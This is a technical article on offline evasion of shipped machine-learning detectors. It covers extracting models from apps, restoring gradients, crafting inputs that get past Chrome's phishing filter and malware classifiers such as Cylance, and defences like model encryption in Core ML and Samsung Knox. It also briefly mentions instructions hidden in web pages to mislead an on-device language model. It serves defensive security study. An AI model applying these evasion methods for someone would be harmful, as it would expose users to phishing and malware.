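# Protecting deployed models from offline evasion: encrypted model files, server-side models and canary models

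## What offline evasion is and what a local copy gives an attacker

In offline evasion, an attacker obtains a copy of a deployed machine-learning model, privately finds inputs that it misclassifies, and uses them in a real attack only once they work on the copy. For example, an antivirus vendor trains a model to recognise malicious files and ships it inside a product that anyone can buy. A malware author buys the product, installs it on a spare machine and scans a file. If the detector flags the file, the author changes it and scans again. The author sends the file to victims only after it passes a scan.

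Criminals work this way. In 2026 the security company Sophos found the private test lab of an active ransomware group. One machine there ran Sophos's own product, another ran a competitor's, and a third ran neither, for comparison, according to Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026). Other criminals could rent similar testing services. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes in *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated* how criminals disguised their malware, checked on AVCheck or a similar service whether antivirus programs caught it, and only then deployed it. In May 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas announced the seizure of four domains that sold such services (*Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*).

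Commercial detectors combine learned models with signatures, hand-written rules and human analysts, so these trials tested whole products. The learned model adds a weakness because an attacker who has a copy can calculate which changes will alter its output, whereas with a rule they would have to guess.

### The attacker's problem

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "evasion" for attacks in which someone modifies an input to an already trained model so that the model's answer changes to one the attacker wants. The modified input is an adversarial example. Write $f(x)$ for the model's answer on an input $x$, and $t$ for the answer the attacker wants, such as "harmless". The attacker has to find a change $d$ such that

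$$f(x+d)=t,\qquad c(d)\le B,\qquad x+d\in W(x).$$

Here $c(d)$ measures the resources the change $d$ requires, $B$ is the attacker's limit on those resources, and $W(x)$ is the set of inputs that still do the job $x$ was meant to do. In research on images, $c(d)$ is usually the size of the change. If no pixel value changes by more than a small amount, a person still sees the same picture, so the condition on $W(x)$ is met automatically.

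For programs, $W(x)$ is the hard part. A program with arbitrary bytes altered will probably crash, and NIST notes that methods borrowed from images tend to produce unusable examples on network traffic and other constrained data. The plus sign here stands for any permitted edit. When the antivirus company Kaspersky attacked a malware model similar to its own product's, it only added material to files, because additions rarely disturb how a program runs.

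Researchers have tried for a decade to make $f$ resist evasion, with limited success. NIST identifies three approaches that have held up: training on adversarial examples with their correct labels, averaging the model's answers over noisy versions of the input, and formally verifying its behaviour. All three reduce accuracy or require a great deal of computation, and stronger attacks have defeated many of the other proposals. A defender who cannot make $f$ reliable can still try to control who can evaluate it and monitor those evaluations. Evasion is offline when the attacker evaluates $f$, or something close to it, where the defender cannot monitor the evaluations.

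### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its structure. NIST's definition also requires knowledge of the training data, which no file on a phone contains. Work on shipped models drops that requirement. For instance, *Mind Your Boundaries* (2026) treats anyone who has extracted the model from an app as a white-box attacker.

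The weights let an attacker compute the gradient, which gives, for each number in the input, the direction and rate at which the model's output would change if that number changed slightly. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) studied the nude-image detector that Google ships on Android phones. Its input is a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. With a white-box copy in a suitable format, an attacker can compute the gradient for all of them in one backward pass through the network. An attacker without the weights who changed each number in turn would need more than 150,000 queries to get roughly the same information.

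An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, and how much they can do depends on what those outputs contain. If the detector returns exact scores and an edit lowers a file's maliciousness score from 0.97 to 0.93, the attacker learns that the edit helps, and can estimate a gradient from many such comparisons. If the detector returns only "malicious" or "harmless", most edits produce no visible difference, and the attacker has to search along the boundary where the label flips. Even so, NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

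Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as knowing the structure but not the weights. Kaspersky ties the three levels to where a malware detector runs. If the whole detector sits in the customer's software, an attacker can take it apart and gain white-box access, as researchers did with the antivirus product Cylance. If the software only computes a summary of each file and sends that to a model on the company's servers, the attacker can learn how the software builds the summary and collect verdicts, but never holds the model. If the software sends raw files to the company and the whole detector runs there, the attacker sees only the verdicts. Kaspersky considers this design the hardest to attack, though legal limits and network traffic make it impractical for every file on every machine.

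A local copy lets an attacker run as many trials as they like, but it does not by itself give them white-box access. Someone who scans files with a purchased product may not know the model's weights. Unlimited trials may still matter more in practice than gradients. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers went through 4,600 web pages that the model had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, which does not require gradients.

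### Surrogate models and transfer

An attacker who cannot get the real model can prepare inputs on a surrogate model that resembles the target. They might train the surrogate on the target's outputs for a set of queries, or train several models on similar data without querying the target. They then run a white-box attack on the surrogate and send the result to the target. This works because adversarial examples built on one model tend to fool others, a property called transfer.

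Researchers only partly understand why adversarial examples transfer between models. NIST reports evidence that separately trained models learn overlapping decision boundaries, and that an attack's success depends on the target's inherent vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. In Kaspersky's trial, examples built on surrogates worked about as well as those built on the original. An attacker without the weights may therefore still be able to practise on a surrogate, though it is a worse copy of the model.

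### What the attacker gains by working in private

An attacker with a local copy of a model can run trials almost for free, as fast as their hardware allows. If the model runs on a server instead, its operator can charge per query, slow a customer down or close an account.

The defender also doesn't see the queries an attacker makes to a local copy. Anyone who buys a product that contains a model has access to that model and can send it odd queries at home. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) criticises evasion research for assuming full access to the model and unlimited queries. One of its examples is a published attack on a model that audits access to hospital records. The attack assumes that a nurse or doctor knows the model's internals, but a real nurse would have to request access to the model, which is suspicious in itself, and then send it many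 odd queries. This criticism is fair for models an organisation keeps to itself, but it loses most of its force for models that ship in products.

An attacker's trials on a local copy stay private only if the product sends no reports to its maker, or still works when the attacker blocks those reports. *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* says Sophos analysts noticed the ransomware group's lab because a test machine had registered in a customer's account and raised alerts about the files on it.

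The remaining advantage of a local copy is that an attacker can confirm an attack works before using it. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists this technique as "Verify Attack". In the 2026.07 release's description, an attacker tests the attack through a query interface or on an offline copy, and can then carry it out at a time of their choosing. MITRE adds that the attacker may test the attack once and then use it against many devices running the same model, and that the test is hard to detect because the defender receives few queries or none.

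An attack can be reused across devices because every user normally gets the same model in the same package. Guyomard and colleagues altered harmless pictures until their extracted copy classified them as explicit, then sent them to an Android phone, where Google's messaging app blurred all of them. Since Android devices share the model, the same pictures should work on any of them until Google changes it. An update may break the attack, and the attacker then has to get the new version and start again. Attackers can also overestimate their success. Help Net Security reports that documents in the ransomware group's lab recorded rising success rates that the test data available to Sophos did not support.

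### Four attackers, ranked by power over the device

How much a protection achieves depends on what the attacker can do to the machine that holds the copy. Four levels are enough to separate the protections:

1. The package reader has the app or installer file and nothing more. They unpack it and look for the model, which is often a separate file in a recognisable format. Guyomard and colleagues recovered Google's detector this way, without running the app.
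2. The app instrumenter runs the app on a device of their own and observes its memory and function calls from inside. If the app decrypts its model before use, this attacker can copy it at that moment.
3. The system controller commands the operating system as well. They can read the memory of any ordinary program and switch off checks that an app relies on.
4. The laboratory attacker has measuring equipment and physical possession of the hardware, and can record its power use or electromagnetic emissions or read its memory chips.

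The app instrumenter and the system controller overlap, since instrumenting an app often takes elevated rights on the device, which the owner of a phone or PC can frequently obtain. The laboratory attacker is rarer, but *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 61 attack and defence papers, concludes that physical attacks bypass software protections altogether. Such an attacker often recovers the model's structure but not its weights, and the structure helps mainly with building a surrogate. Some related attacks, such as timing a processor's shared cache, need only a program on the same device.

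In *SoK*, a survey of security for AI on phones, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) judge model extraction practical when attackers control the installation, and harder when the model is running on someone else's device. Attackers need only their own device to prepare an offline evasion attack. The researchers are more sceptical about the final step, getting the prepared input into the victim's model, because the phone's owner normally decides what goes into it. For example, a stranger cannot easily tamper with a photo someone takes of their own skin for a cancer-screening app. That objection is weaker for malware detectors, spam filters and image filters in messaging apps, because they are built to check material that strangers send.

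### Evasion is not theft

Companies also protect shipped models because they cost money to build. MITRE lists intellectual property theft as a separate harm, in which a thief can use the model without limit and without paying its owner. The same protections help against both theft and evasion, and Huang and colleagues point out that keeping a model confidential also hampers later attacks that depend on its internals.

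Research on defences has mostly addressed theft. Of the 44 defence papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, 27 address intellectual property and none explicitly addresses adversarial attacks. Yet adversarial attacks are the largest group among the 17 attack papers, with six papers compared with four on intellectual property. These counts depend somewhat on how papers are sorted. The review classifies each attack paper by its main technique, so a paper that extracts a model in order to evade it counts as intellectual property. But sorting is unlikely to explain such a wide gap among the defence papers.

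A model thief and an evader need different things. The thief wants a model that performs as well as the original and runs in the thief's own product. The evader can use a rough surrogate that shares enough of the original's mistakes, or can leave the model inside the original app and keep feeding it files. A protection that makes a stolen model useless outside its app may therefore stop the thief but barely hinder the evader. Watermarking lets an owner prove later that a model is theirs, but it doesn't prevent evasion. A defence paper's finding that the thief's copy lost most of its accuracy is evidence about evasion only if someone also tried to build adversarial examples on that copy.

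### The protections

Encrypting the model file prevents an attacker who reads the app package from getting a usable copy, but the app must decrypt the model to run it. Obfuscation rewrites the model so that it computes the same function but is harder to read or extract, and some schemes also tie it to one app so that it fails elsewhere. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of the processor whose memory even the operating system is meant to be unable to read, so a model inside it should be out of reach of an attacker who controls the system. If the model stays on a server, the attacker doesn't get the file and can only send queries, which the provider can count, limit and inspect. A canary model is one the defender plants to trigger an alert when someone loads it or when an input tuned against it arrives. A decoy model is a canary that attackers can study while a hidden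 model makes the real decision. Traced copies differ slightly between recipients so that the defender can tell whose copy was used to build an attack.

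## How a local copy is turned into an input that evades the model

An attacker who starts from a shipped product has up to six steps to complete: obtain the product, find the model and the code that prepares its inputs, get the model running outside the product, search for a change to the input that flips the model's answer, confirm that the change works on the real product, and deliver the changed input to a victim's copy. A malware author who rescans files with a purchased antivirus product, for example, never extracts the model. A defender can make each step somewhat harder.

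### Obtaining the product and finding the model

An attacker can obtain a phone app for almost nothing. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) collected 173,905 Android apps and found that 674 contained TensorFlow Lite, a widely used library for running models on phones. They unpacked those apps, searched for the library's usual file extension and extracted 244 models. A defender can hardly restrict who downloads a free app, but the maker of a business security product can vet buyers and require every installation to register. Sophos noticed the ransomware group's lab through such a registration.

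Searching by file extension works only if the developer left the model in a recognisable file. Miao, Feng and colleagues, in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, needed another way to find the image classifier that Google's Chrome browser uses to detect phishing pages, which are fake pages that collect passwords. They had the source code of Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome, but it runs to tens of millions of lines. So they watched which functions ran when the browser blocked a phishing page, and copied the model from memory as the browser loaded it. They preferred this to copying the file on disk because Google might have updated the model since installation. Copying a model from memory also often bypasses file encryption.

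The attacker also needs the code that turns a photo or a page into the numbers the model expects. *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) shows an object detector that gave wrong results when its input was resized to 256 by 256 pixels instead of 300 by 300. The paper's tool, ASTM, starts where the app calls the model library. It traces the program backwards to collect every statement that affects the model's input, and forwards to collect every statement that uses the output. It translates those statements into a program that runs on a PC. On 100 models from commercial apps, recovering the code and rebuilding the model took a median of 17 seconds. Developers can slow this down by packing the app, which hides its code until it runs. ASTM doesn't handle packed apps, and Wu and colleagues suggest unpacking them with other tools first.

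### Why shipped models give no gradients, and how researchers restored them

A model extracted from an app usually gives answers but no gradients. Training software includes the machinery for computing gradients, while libraries for phones leave it out because an app only needs answers. Phone models also tend to store their numbers coarsely. Chrome's classifier uses 8-bit whole numbers where ordinary training software uses 32-bit decimals, which makes the model 75% smaller. The conversion, called quantization, works like this:

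$$Q=\operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{R}{S}+Z\right),\qquad R\approx S\,(Q-Z).$$

Here $R$ is the original value, $Q$ is the stored whole number between 0 and 255, $S$ is a scale, and $Z$ is the whole number that represents zero. In an example from Miao and colleagues, $S$ is about 0.4057 and $Z$ is 131, so a value of 2.365 becomes 136.83 and rounds to 137. A slightly larger value, 2.370, also rounds to 137. Because a small change in $R$ usually leaves $Q$ unchanged, the gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show an attacker which way to change the input.

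Developers choose this format for its speed and small size. Any protection it gives is a side effect and is easy to undo, because the model file contains $S$ and $Z$.

Zhou and colleagues first tried existing conversion tools, which turned only 16 of their 244 models into a form that supports gradients. They then built REOM, a tool that repairs the failed conversions. REOM turns stored whole-number weights back into decimals, deletes the conversion steps that the phone format needed, and replaces operations that exist only in phone libraries with combinations of ordinary ones. For example, it replaces the rounding formula above with a division, an addition and a cut-off at 0 and 255, omitting the rounding so that a gradient can pass through. For an unknown operation, REOM looks for one with a similar name and accepts it if the outputs nearly match on 100 random inputs.

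REOM converted 226 of the 244 models, or 92.6%. On nine models with public test images, the converted version's accuracy stayed within 1.4 percentage points of the original's. All 18 failures came from custom or outdated operations that the tool could not match. A defender could block this conversion by writing custom operations, and Zhou and colleagues also suggest splitting a model across several files. Either measure probably does more to delay an attacker than to stop one, since someone who studies the app's code can work out what the custom operation does and add a rule for it.

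ASTM achieves the same result by writing a new model in ordinary training software. It reads the sequence of operations from the shipped model and works out missing settings from the dimensions of the data going in and out. ASTM appears to be an early version of TIM, the tool presented in *TIM* (2024). Both tools recover the model and its input processing. *TIM* also tested its tool on 100 commercial models and restored gradients in them.

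### Searching for a change that works

With gradients available, the attacker changes the input in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the model's error, and keeps the total change under a limit. Zhou and colleagues ran up to 400 such steps per image on nine image classifiers. For comparison, they prepared the same attacks on surrogates, similar public models they had trained further on data for the same task. They gave both sets of images to the original phone models. The table shows how often the original misclassified an image it had classified correctly before the attack. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares of the changes to individual pixel values.

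| Limit on the size of the change | Restored gradients: median of nine models (range) | Surrogate: median of nine models (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 41.8% (0.6–89.0%) | 0.6% (0–4.6%) |
| 0.1 | 53.8% (14.8–96.1%) | 2.7% (0.2–19.6%) |
| 1.0 | 99.9% (96.3–100%) | 12.4% (2.0–41.4%) |

The paper's abstract reports that the attack's success rate rose from 10.23% to 89.03% while the changes to the images became a hundred times smaller. Both figures come from the model most easily fooled by tiny changes. At the smallest limit on the size of the changes, four of the nine models misclassified fewer than 3% of the altered images. The advantage of restored gradients over surrogates is much more consistent across models. At the largest limit, attacks using restored gradients succeeded on at least 96% of images for every model, while no surrogate got above 42%.

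Those figures count any wrong answer as a success. When the researchers required one particular wrong answer, the success rate ranged from 72% to almost 100% at the largest limit and stayed below 20% at the smallest. For a detector with only two answers, the two measures are the same, because the only wrong answer on a malicious input is "harmless". However, all nine models recognised things like fruit, birds and plant diseases rather than malicious inputs, and an attacker can change any pixel in such images without breaking anything.

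Wu and colleagues tested more models, 100 commercial ones. They found 56 vulnerable with a change budget of 8, presumably on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, and 78 vulnerable with a budget of 16. They counted a classifier as vulnerable if the attack changed its answer on more than 60% of test images, and they tested each model on only 20 images. Of the 100 models, 62 restyle or sharpen pictures and make no judgement that anyone would want to evade. The researchers counted those as vulnerable if the output picture changed a lot. The 56% figure shows that automatic tools can attack commercial models in bulk, but it doesn't measure how often shipped detectors fail.

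At this stage a defender can train a more robust model or update it often.

### Confirming the change on the real product

An input that fools the rebuilt model may fail on the original, because rounding and input processing can differ slightly between the two. The attacker therefore tests the input on the product, which may report the test to its maker.

Chrome doesn't run its phishing classifier on pages with local addresses, so an attacker can't test a page just by hosting it on their own machine. Miao and colleagues switched off the address check in their own build of Chromium. With a closed product, an attacker would have to modify the program without its source code or put the test page on a public address, where a failed trial might alert the maker to it.

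### Chrome's phishing filter from 2016 onwards

Researchers have attacked the same widely used filter repeatedly, which makes it possible to see what changed when its maker responded. In 2016 the filter was a simple scoring formula that ran inside the browser. Liang, Su and colleagues, in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, found that it extracted features from a page's address, structure and words, and combined them through 2,130 rules:

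$$L=w_1+\sum_{i=2}^{2130} w_i\prod_j v_{ij},\qquad \text{score}=\frac{e^{L}}{1+e^{L}}.$$

Each rule $i$ has a weight $w_i$ and, apart from the first, between one and four features. The value $v_{ij}$ of a feature lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 if the page lacks that feature. If the score was at least 0.5 (equivalently, $L\ge 0$), the browser asked Google's servers about the page. Otherwise it treated the page as legitimate, so an attacker who got past the local formula also avoided the closer inspection on the server.

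Google had tried to hide the features by hashing them. A hash function turns a piece of text into a fixed-length code, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the text. But anyone can hash a long list of likely words and web addresses and see which codes match. Liang and colleagues recovered 815 of the 1,009 hashed features this way in about a dozen hours. The weights weren't hashed, so the researchers could read them from the computer's memory. They fully recovered 1,807 rules (84.8%), partly recovered another 196 and couldn't read the other 127.

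Partial recovery was useful because removing a single feature that a rule needs makes the product in the formula zero, so the whole rule drops out. Suppose a page has $L=1$, which gives a score of 0.73. Removing a feature needed by a recovered rule with weight 2.52 lowers $L$ to −1.52 and the score to 0.18. The researchers could also add features that triggered rules with negative weights. They edited 100 real phishing pages, and all 100 got past the filter in the latest version of Chrome.

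Edits of this kind can spoil a page's appearance or stop it working, and Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020) criticized the 2016 attack for this in *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*. Their own attacks preserved the page's appearance and function and still evaded the filter every time, in under a second per site on average. The attacks succeeded whether the attacker knew the filter's rules and weights, only the rules, or neither. An attacker who knew neither needed unlimited trials and the filter's exact score for each one, and a local copy provides both.

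Lei and colleagues note that Google retrained the filter daily, so an attacker's knowledge of the weights soon went out of date. However, the attack that used only the rules worked without the weights. Retraining the weights while keeping the same rules is therefore a weak defence, although it may still stop a page that an attacker prepared earlier from evading the filter. Some of the altered pages also evaded TrafficLight, a phishing detector from the security company Bitdefender, with success rates of up to 81.25%, although the researchers knew nothing about its internals.

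Lei and colleagues proposed a defence called Pelican, which compares a page's structure with that of recently detected phishing pages. It caught all 915 altered pages in their test. However, Pelican depends on a similar page having already been detected, and an attacker who practises offline never has to publish the unaltered version, so it is more promising against attackers who recycle known pages.

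By 2023 Google had added an image classifier alongside the blacklist and the scoring formula. It takes a screenshot of the page, shrinks it to 48 by 48 pixels, enlarges that to 224 by 224 and passes it to a neural network. The network outputs one score for "benign" and one for each of 18 kinds of phishing, which probably correspond to imitated companies such as PayPal or Netflix. Editing features was no longer enough, because an attacker now had to change how the page looked without making victims suspicious.

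Miao and colleagues rebuilt the network so that they could compute its gradients, and used these to find a small picture that it classified as harmless. They then used optimisation to find a full-size page that would shrink to that picture while looking as much like the original page as possible. All 135 phishing pages in their test got past the image classifier. Each page took an average of 10.7 minutes on a laptop-class processor, about 88 seconds of which went on finding the small picture. Only 20 of the pages also had to be changed to pass the older scoring formula. The new classifier increased the time needed for evasion from under a second to several minutes, but an attacker only has to do this work once per page and can then show the page to any number of people.

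The researchers tested whether people would notice the changes by showing altered and unaltered phishing pages to 23 computer science students and asking them to point out anything odd. The students located a change on 34% of the altered pages and reported one on 33% of the unaltered pages. They knew to look for changes, so ordinary users would probably notice fewer.

The researchers in the same study also tested two simple defences. After they retrained the classifier on 50 of the altered pages, it caught all of the other 85. Smoothing the screenshots before classifying them caught 92 of the 135. But these pages had been tuned against the original classifier, and the researchers didn't test pages tuned against either defence or report false alarm rates.

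The latest dated account of how Chrome divides the work is Rubery's September 2025 answer to a question on the Chromium developers' mailing list, *How visual model in client-side detection works?* (Rubery, 2025). When the local image classifier gives a page a high score, the browser sends data about the page to Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites. A larger model there examines the data, and the server decides whether Chrome should warn the user. Chromium's source code shows that Google's servers also deliver the local model and can withdraw a faulty one.

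This arrangement hides the larger model from attackers, but a page that scores low on the small local model still doesn't trigger the server check, just as in 2016. Other checks can still catch the page. According to Google's *How Chrome Safe Browsing keeps your browsing data private*, Chrome also compares sites with Google's lists, and checks a page with Google when someone types a previously saved password into a new site. Users who choose Enhanced Protection send more data, including addresses and samples of page content.

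For those users, Google added another local model in May 2025. *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) explains that Chrome runs Gemini Nano, a small language model, on a page's contents when the page does certain suspicious things, such as trying to take over the keyboard. Chrome sends the model's findings to Safe Browsing, which combines them with other information and gives the verdict. An attacker can study Gemini Nano on their own computer, but can't learn the verdict without revealing something about the page to Google. They could still try to avoid the behaviour that triggers the check. Bawa and colleagues say Google is researching defences against evasion by timing and against instructions hidden in a page to mislead the model.

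Google has a practical reason to keep part of the detection on the device. The average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, and some sites show Google's crawlers a different page from the one victims see. If all detection ran on the server, Google would either miss those pages or have to receive much more of what people browse.

### The Cylance case

Cylance PROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or benign, failed in a similar way in 2019. Researchers at Skylight Cyber discovered that the network gave far too much weight to certain details of a file. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) links this to an unusual design meant to let the product recognise trusted software. An attacker could make most known malware look benign by appending text to the file, without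 rewriting the malware. CERT, which publishes warnings about software flaws, judged that even unsophisticated attackers could do this.

The researchers reported that about 85% of the malicious files they tested evaded the model. Cylance reported 50%, based on internal tests. CERT's note doesn't describe either set of files, so the two figures may not be comparable. The difference matters less when attackers have a local copy, because they can test altered files in private and send only one that passed. If each altered file had an independent chance $p$ of passing, an attacker would need $1/p$ files on average to find one that works, which is about 1.2 at the researchers' rate and 2 at Cylance's. Real failures are probably not independent, since some malware may resist every variant of the trick.

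Cylance learned of the flaw on 18 July 2019 and distributed a fix automatically three days later. The company added checks for tampering with the features, adjusted the model to detect when a feature carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It said it had fully fixed the flaw. CERT Coordination Center agreed that the fix should stop the published trick but doubted that it would stop similar ones, because the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for manipulation.

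CERT based that doubt on how easily researchers had fooled neural networks in other fields, but acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes them harder to manipulate. Kaspersky attacked a malware model similar to its own, also only by adding material to files, and the result gives some support to CERT's doubt.

### Delivering the input

Huang and colleagues caution that having a copy of the model does not let an attacker control the input to someone else's copy. The attacker must either alter the victim's input or get the victim to install a modified app, and the researchers consider both impractical and detectable once the genuine app is on the victim's phone.

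This obstacle hardly exists for malware, because the attacker writes the file and the victim's antivirus product has to scan it.

Phishing authors also control the whole input. To evade Chrome's image classifier, the page has to shrink to the intended 48 by 48 picture in the victim's browser, and a different window size could change the result. Miao and colleagues report no tests across window sizes. A web page can adapt to the window, so this seems to make the attack more work without preventing it.

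Whether an attacker can fool an app through its camera depends on who controls the scene. Wu and colleagues built three attacks that worked on real apps without access to the victim's phone. A patterned tablecloth raised one app's confidence that a knife was a hot dog from 0.006 to 0.97. Paper tape on a road made a navigation app's lane detector miss or misidentify lanes. A background of dotted lines on a receipt cut a receipt recogniser's confidence from 0.99 to about 0.10. The attacker has to lay the tablecloth on the victim's table, but anyone with access to the road can place the tape. For the receipt, the researchers imagine a competitor of the app's maker working with the company that prints receipts.

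Physical changes must also work from different viewing angles. Wu and colleagues prepared the tablecloth using 50 images of the knife at various sizes and rotations, and the tape using 20 photos of the road. An attacker can rarely arrange what someone else photographs. But when an app checks its own user, for instance by examining a photo of an identity document, the user both holds the local copy and decides what the camera sees.

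Even when attackers control the input, a defender can run it through other detectors. The CERT Coordination Center recommended that Cylance's customers also scan downloads at the network, web proxy or mail server. A malware author who has tested only against Cylance would then have to evade detectors they may not have a copy of.

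## Encrypting the model file

Encrypting a model file scrambles it with a secret key, so someone with the app package but not the key can't read the weights. Because the app must decrypt the model to run it, the user's device usually needs the key too.

### From the developer's machine to the phone's memory

Many schemes use two layers of keys. The developer encrypts the model $M$ with a data key $K$. They then either leave $K$ on a server or encrypt it with a second key $K'$ and ship the result with the model:

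$$C=E_K(M),\qquad W=E_{K'}(K).$$

Here $E$ is encryption, $C$ is the encrypted model and $W$ is the wrapped (encrypted) data key. On the phone, the app or the operating system gets $K$ from the server, or unwraps $W$ using $K'$. It then computes $M=D_K(C)$, where $D$ is decryption, and passes $M$ to the library that runs models. The second layer is convenient because every customer can download the same large file $C$ and the small wrapped key can differ between devices.

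The cipher is rarely the weak point. Apple and Samsung both use AES, a standard cipher with no known practical way to break it without the key. Attackers therefore try to get the key or wait until the device has decrypted the model.

The table shows what happens to one model file in a scheme where the phone fetches the key from a server the first time it loads the model.

| Stage | Do readable weights exist? | Where is a usable key? |
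|---|---|---|
| Build | Yes, on the developer's machine | With the developer and on the key server |
| Download | No | Not in the download |
| Storage on the phone | No | Only on the server at first; after the first load, also on the phone |
| Loading | Yes, in the phone's memory | On the phone |
| Inference | Yes, in the phone's memory | On the phone, though the model no longer needs it |

An attacker can observe only the download and storage stages by reading the package, but can also observe the last two stages by running the app on their own phone.

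### Where to keep the key

The easiest place to keep the key is in the app's code. The app then works offline from the first launch, and the developer needs no server. However, everyone who has the app also has the key, and a patient attacker can find it by studying the program. Every installation usually contains the same key, so an attacker who finds it once can decrypt the model in all of them. Developers often hide the key by splitting it up or computing it from several pieces, which makes it take longer to find.

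A developer can instead keep the key on a server that releases it only after a check. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) describes apps that load their model only if the user has a valid token, which a remote server generally issues while the app is running. The server might also require attestation, in which the phone's hardware certifies what software is running on it. These checks stop people who copied the file without buying the product. They do much less against offline evasion, because the attacker can often pass them as a paying customer with a genuine phone.

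A check also gives little protection if the credential it relies on is easy to steal. Some companies sell ready-made models to app developers in a software kit that checks a licence before decrypting the model. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) found that developers usually shipped the licence unprotected inside the app, where anyone could copy it. They found 60 cases of different apps sharing a licence, including one licence used by 12 companies.

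The third option is a hardware key store, a chip or an isolated part of the processor that holds the key and uses it only under set conditions. An attacker who copies the phone's storage to another machine doesn't get the key. But an evader needs the model, and even if the hardware protects the key perfectly, the evader can copy the model from any ordinary program that receives it decrypted.

### Apple's Core ML

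In 2020, Apple added model encryption to Core ML, its library for running models inside apps. *Use model deployment and security with Core ML* (Katti and Durant, 2020) explains how it works. The developer requests a key through Xcode, Apple's programming tool. Apple's servers generate and store the key, then send back a copy that the developer can share with their team. Xcode compiles the model into the form that phones use and encrypts it. When the app first loads the model, the operating system fetches the key from Apple and stores it on the device, so later loads need no network connection. The model is decrypted only in memory, so the file in storage stays encrypted.

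Security consultant Dawid Pastuszak (2026) reverse-engineered this system. In *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, he reports that Core ML uses AES with a 128-bit key and leaves the key download and decryption to FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system. His account differs from Apple's on two points. He writes that the key is uploaded to Apple's server, whereas Katti and Durant say Apple's servers create it. He also writes that Xcode encrypts the compiled model automatically, but Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App* tells developers to turn on encryption with a compiler setting for each model they bundle with an app, so a developer who skips this step ships a readable model.

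Pastuszak couldn't recover the key because Apple had heavily obfuscated the code that requests it and the code that retrieves the stored copy. So he left the file encrypted, attached a debugger to a running app, and ran the app's own copy of the model on inputs he chose.

That let him query the model as a black box without limit, and neither Apple nor the app's developer could see the queries. His article doesn't describe an attempt to copy the decrypted model out of memory, so it doesn't show how hard that would be.

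According to Crosley's *Core ML On-Device Inference*, Apple in 2026 named a newer framework, Core AI, as the direction for new neural-network work, though apps continue to use Core ML.

### Samsung Knox

Samsung's Knox security platform moves decryption out of the app. Samsung's *Securing ML models* describes a chain of keys that begins with a pair called the model origin key. Anyone can encrypt a model with the public half, which comes with Samsung's encryption tool, but only the private half can decrypt it. Samsung's key server sends the private half to each phone once, after the phone passes attestation, and encrypts it so that only a phone with a valid built-in device key can read it. On the phone, the private half goes to a small trusted program inside TrustZone, an isolated part of the processor.

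For each model, the encryption tool generates a random root key $R$ and derives two more keys from it:

$$K_{\text{dec}}=H(R,s,c_1),\qquad K_{\text{val}}=H(R,s,c_2).$$

$H$ is a keyed hash function, $s$ is a random value chosen for this file, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are two different fixed strings. Someone who learns one derived key can't work out the other from it. The tool encrypts the model with $K_{\text{dec}}$, encrypts $R$ with the public half of the origin key, and puts both results in the package.

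The package also contains a policy that lists the name, developer key and minimum version of each app allowed to use the model. The tool uses $K_{\text{val}}$ to compute a check code over the policy and the model's other metadata. If an attacker adds their own app to the list, the code no longer matches and the trusted program does not help decrypt the model.

In Samsung's *Encrypt and execute model*, an app uses the model by sending the package to a Knox service on the phone, which checks the app against the policy. The trusted program derives $K_{\text{dec}}$ and gives it to the service. The service decrypts the model, passes it to the hardware that will run it, and returns only the model's outputs to the app. An attacker who instruments the app should therefore find no weights in the app's memory.

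The trusted program protects the keys further up the chain, but the decrypted model is held outside it. The model sits in memory that the Knox service shares with other system services, and in hardware such as the graphics processor, where Samsung says model data can remain for some time after the app has finished with it. An attacker who controls the operating system might be able to read the model from either place. Knox releases keys only to phones running trusted firmware, so installing a modified operating system wouldn't be enough. The attacker would have to take over a phone that still passes Samsung's checks, for example through a flaw in the running system.

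Samsung's documentation warns developers that an app on the list of those permitted to use a model can also attack it through black-box queries. The policy keeps out an attacker's own app, but the attacker can still feed photos or files into a permitted one.

### How many shipped models are encrypted

Early surveys of Android apps found that most models had no protection. *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) examined the 16,500 most popular free apps on Google Play in September 2018 and found 211 that used deep learning. The researchers could assess the protection of 120 models. Developers had encrypted 23 of these (19.2%), under a generous definition that included custom file formats standard software couldn't open. They had only removed meaningful names, such as layer labels, from another 24, and the remaining 73 were fully readable. The researchers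 knew of no model library that offered encryption at the time, so developers had to build their own.

Sun and colleagues ran a larger survey, of 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. They searched each package for the names of known model libraries and for files that looked like models, and identified 1,468 apps that used machine learning on the device. To tell whether a model file was encrypted, they measured its entropy:

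$$H=-\sum_{b=0}^{255}p_b\log_2 p_b,$$

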